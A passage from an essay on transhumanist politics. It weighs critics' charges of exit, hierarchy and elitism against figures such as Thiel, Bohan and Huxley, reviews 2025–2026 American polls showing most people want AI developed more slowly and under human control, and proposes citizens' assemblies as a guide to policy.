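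Bostrom concluded from such numbers that safety matters more than speed. But this caution can justify a long wait for AGI, during which more than a billion people could die. So Thomas is right that these calculations can outweigh the interests of everyone alive. He is less convincing when he suggests that people who use them stop caring about present harms. Effective altruists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent malaria, and most transhumanist programmes cite diseases that people have now as a reason to build AGI.

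Exit means escaping shared obligations by moving to Mars, a bunker or a place with lower taxes. Thiel has written that he no longer believes "freedom and democracy are compatible". Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, is a working example. Its investors include a fund that Patri Friedman runs with Thiel's backing, and a company there has sold an experimental gene therapy that American regulators have not approved. Some patients may welcome the choice. But when the Honduran congress repealed the law that allowed the zone in 2022, the company that runs Próspera sued the country for almost $11 billion, which is at least several hundred dollars per resident.

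Exit is not much use as a policy for AGI, since nobody can escape a superintelligence by moving away. The Transhumanist Party takes the opposite approach when it testifies to the Nevada legislature.

Thomas's third charge, hierarchy, is that up-wingers rank people by intelligence and think the cleverest should decide. His clearest example is the transhumanist writer Elise Bohan, who expects AI to take most jobs and make inequality worse. He reports that she proposes better drugs and virtual worlds to keep people content, rather than redistribution. He also cites Steve Fuller, who wrote that a capacity for self-assertion "marks you as worthy of rights". Thomas takes this to mean that people who are not at the top have no right to exist, a reading that goes well beyond the words he quotes.

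Bohan's proposal differs greatly from the Transhumanist Party's, which would pay everyone a basic income. But the party also accepts some hierarchy, since the level 5 rule in its Bill of Rights is an example of the habit Thomas objects to.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, makes the charge more fiercely, describing a "cult of AI" whose billionaire believers want to replace democracy with their own rule over people they no longer need. She weakens her case by also treating the expectation of AGI as hype. Machines that prove famous theorems and finish a large share of freelance projects are not hype, even if uploaded minds still are. Her fear about power does not depend on AI failing, because if AGI never worked, its owners would lose their money and workers would keep their bargaining power.

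### Experts and the common man

Bell and Taillandier reach a related conclusion without taking a side. The preference they found for re-engineering people over designing institutions goes back at least to Haldane. His reason, given in 1924, was that politics had always had to find institutions that suited human nature, but selective breeding might one day change people's character as quickly as their institutions.

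They also find that socialist and liberal transhumanists share a "vanguardism", in which scientists or entrepreneurs identify humanity's priorities and pursue them on everyone's behalf. Haldane saw biologists as the vanguard, while in Silicon Valley it is founders and investors. So the elitism that Thomas finds on the right was also present on the left from the beginning. Public ownership of AGI would not remove it if a board of experts chose the goals.

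The finding describes a tendency, and Stolyarov's voting reforms and Hughes's plans for transnational institutions are exceptions. Preferring a technical solution is also not always wrong. Vaccination did far more against smallpox than better quarantine laws could have, though getting the vaccine to everyone took an international campaign.

Senator Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, made a conservative version of the charge at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He argued that America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, that transhumanists reject that worth, and that AI threatens that liberty. He said that farmers and construction workers make their living with their bodies, while transhumanists want to leave the body behind.

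Hawley's main evidence is Huxley's remark that the universe is becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley takes the few to be an elite who would rule the rest. But Huxley went on to complain that poverty, disease and overwork had kept most people from realising their possibilities, and he wanted that to change. When he called ugly towns immoral, he meant that the people living in them deserved better. Huxley's demand for "quality of people" is stronger evidence for Hawley's reading.

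He also assumes too quickly that people who dislike human weakness despise human beings. A mother who wants a cure for her son's leukaemia does not think less of him for being ill. But some transhumanists do write about people with contempt. Bohan calls humans "ape-brained meatsacks", and a construction worker who read that would be right to feel that she did not care about his interests.

Hawley's argument about liberty is stronger. He says that each recent technology has moved power from ordinary people to a few companies, and that a man with no work to do cannot be independent. The technoprogressive MacDermant makes a similar argument about owners who no longer need workers. But MacDermant's side would share out what the machines produce, while Hawley would reserve most jobs for humans and let only humans drive cars and trucks.

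His rule would protect millions of drivers' jobs, but it could also lead to more road deaths. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. If automated vehicles halved that number, keeping human drivers would mean 20,000 more deaths a year, and many of the dead would be the working people he wants to protect. His other proposals, such as government inspection of the most advanced AI systems, do not require a ban.

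### What the public wants

Most Americans do not seem to want AGI sooner. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

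Other pollsters got similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (February 2026) reported that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a YouGov poll that TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* described in the spring, 71% thought AI was moving too fast.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though a person can have this concern and still think extinction very unlikely. Respondents worried even more about people using AI to harm others, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

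CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found Americans optimistic about scientific advances and in favour of slowing AI, but not of stopping it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports similar views. In the poll that TechRadar described, people expected high earners and technology companies to do well and low-paid workers to be at risk. The public therefore largely accepts that AI can bring benefits but disputes that most people will share in them.

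About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important priority for government, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation. A transhumanist party would have to look for voters mainly among people who rank innovation, its favourite cause, well below human control and jobs.

Technoprogressives have a particular difficulty because the voters most likely to support public ownership and a basic income are becoming more afraid of the technology that is supposed to pay for them. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%.

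Even the 8% who think AI is advancing too slowly would be about 21 million adults, roughly 200,000 times the number who wrote in Istvan's name. Few of them are likely to be transhumanists, and some may only want better chatbots. But the party's failure at the polls is not due to a shortage of people who want faster progress.

### Serving people who have not asked

A programme can benefit people who never asked for it. Nobody campaigned for anaesthesia before surgeons had seen it work. In 1969 most Americans told the pollster Louis Harris that producing babies in test tubes was against God's will. Soon after the first such baby was born in 1978, more than half said they would use the method if they could not otherwise have children. If transhumanists had waited for a majority to ask for in vitro fertilisation, millions of people alive today would not have been born.

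The couples who tried it first had agreed to the risk, though, and if it had failed, their neighbours would have been no worse off. Everyone else could watch before deciding. Treatments that an AGI designed could spread in the same way, but people could not refuse the AGI itself and might have no later chance to change their minds.

"Benefiting as many people as possible" can mean doing what will in fact make most lives better, or doing what people would accept if they understood the choice. A small group of experts might be right about what would make most lives better when most voters are wrong. But transhumanists who rely on the first meaning need to be very sure of their forecasts, and they have a poor record of predicting dates. They also need some protection against deceiving themselves, because the people who make the forecasts are often the ones who would own the machines.

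Polls have their own problems, because people may answer without knowing much about AI. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of chatbots in schools. She may not know that AI could help with her husband's Parkinson's disease, or how far companies are from being able to show that their models are safe. A citizens' assembly would be a better guide, because a random sample of the public spends several weekends questioning experts before it votes. A transhumanist party could easily ask for one.

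Members of such an assembly might well ask for what polls already suggest people want: faster medical research, slower development of the most powerful systems, and inspectors whom the companies do not choose. Many transhumanists could support all of that. Those who wanted AGI sooner would have to persuade the public or wait. Hawley and Thomas's criticism of them would be correct if they used a sympathetic billionaire or president to get around the vote.
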